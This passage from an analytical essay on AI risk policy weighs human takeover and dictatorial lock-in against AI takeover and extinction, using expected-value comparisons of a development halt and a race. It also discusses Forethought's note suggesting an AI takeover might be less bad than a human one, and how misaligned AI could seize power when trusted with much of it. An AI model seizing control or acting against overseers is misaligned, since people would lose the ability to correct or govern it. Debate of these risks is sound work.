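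Many dictatorships would pass that test. People under them still fall in love, raise children and enjoy music, and someone might eventually overthrow or reform the regime. Permanent rule would remove that possibility. Forethought warns that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, leans towards the view in its title. People who seize power are often vengeful or cruel, while developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, so an AI that took over might still create a fairly good future. The note also gives good arguments on the other side. An AI takeover would be evidence that this training had failed, and future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. A dictator with nothing left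 to fear might also behave better. In a comment on the forum version, one reader said that people who had considered the question earlier had generally concluded that human takeover was probably better.

That argument affects the value of L and also bears on Barnett and Scher's assumption that loss of control probably means extinction. If an AI takeover could leave people alive and fairly happy, the calculation needs separate rows for "loss of control" and "extinction", and a High for loss of control becomes less alarming.

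Lock-in after a halt may also be less severe than lock-in after a race. A regime without superintelligence still needs human soldiers and officials, so Forethought's reasoning suggests it would be easier to remove. If it is half as bad as a regime that won the race, the break-even value for lock-in after a race rises from 0.83 to 2.5. This difference in severity is probably the best reply to people who oppose a halt because they fear dictatorship.

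Uncertainty about L can also make the ranking depend on the choice of unit. Suppose a reader gives a 60% chance that lock-in is a tenth as bad as extinction and a 40% chance that it is twice as bad. If extinction counts as 1 unit, the average L is 0.86, just above 0.83, so the halt is slightly worse. With the same beliefs, the reader could instead count lock-in as 1 unit and average the badness of extinction, which is 10 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. That average is 6.2, which gives the race a score of 1.96 and the halt 0.71, making the race much worse. Philosophers know this as a version of the two-envelopes problem. Fixing the values of a good future and of extinction, as in the calculation of v, avoids the ambiguity, but it assumes the reader is unsure only about life under the dictatorship.

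### When one catastrophe prevents another

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggested that efforts to prevent coups could do harm. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. A human takeover that prevented an AI takeover would then be an improvement if the AI takeover was otherwise more than about 10% likely.

According to a reply in the same discussion, the risks are connected. If AI systems seize a country and hand it to the person who gave the order, alignment was probably working, so an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 30% overall but 5% where AI systems are that obedient. The coup then replaces an expected loss of 5% with a certain loss of 10%. The reply adds that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems with a lot of power, which would make it easier for misaligned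 ones to take over.

Four separate ratings can mislead because a policy that reduces one risk may also raise or lower another. Barnett and Scher rate lock-in and loss of control in different columns, but checking AI systems for hidden loyalties should reduce both. Putting all development under one government might make it easier to stop a dangerous project, but also easier for the director of the government's program to seize power.

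### Verdicts that survive a change of premise

Advocates can sometimes reply, correctly, that a conclusion holds for every plausible value, so the exact numbers don't matter. This is easy to test. Both sides of the inequality are linear in L, so if the race is worse at L = 0 and at L = 1, it is worse everywhere in between. The starting figures fail this test because the halt is worse at L = 1, scoring 0.45 to the race's 0.40. They would pass if the halt's chance of lock-in were below 35%.

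The test is much easier to pass with MIRI's estimate. If a race carried a 90% chance of extinction and a halt carried a 5% chance, the halt could also carry up to an 85% chance of lock-in and be no worse than the race for someone who thinks lock-in is no worse than extinction. People who share MIRI's view of alignment can therefore disagree a lot about dictatorship and still prefer the halt. MIRI's figure assumes a weak policy response in general, so applying it to a race is a simplification.

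For everyone else, the answer depends on which probabilities they consider plausible. Suppose a race carries a 20–60% chance of extinction and a 10–30% chance of lock-in, while a halt carries a 2–10% chance of extinction and a 10–40% chance of lock-in. The race is not always worse, because with L = 1 it scores 0.30 at the bottom of its ranges, while the halt scores 0.50 at the top of its ranges. If the top of the halt's lock-in range falls from 40% to just under 20%, the race is worse at every value in the ranges. Someone can therefore make the verdict that the race is worse look robust by narrowing a single range.

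The case against a single, government-run race to superintelligence has broader support. Barnett and Scher oppose it mainly because it risks extinction, Hendrycks and colleagues because rivals would attack it, and Forethought advises against centralisation because it could enable coups. A reader who rejects any one of these arguments can still oppose the project because of the others. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, since all three assume that vastly more capable AI may arrive soon. Nor does it show that the project is the worst option. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a hands-off approach, and a reader who fears engineered pandemics more than war or coups could still rank Light-Touch last.

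Barnett and Scher make a more modest proposal: build the ability to halt AI development without deciding to use it. This may make sense under a wider range of assumptions, since even someone who thinks alignment is probably easy might want an off switch in case it isn't. But the monitoring would carry risks even if nobody ever called a halt. If it cut the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points and raised the chance of lock-in by 2, it would be worth building for anyone who thinks lock-in is less than two and a half times as bad as extinction. Barnett and Scher suggest a treaty that imposes the same rules on every country, but they don't settle who should control the ability to halt.
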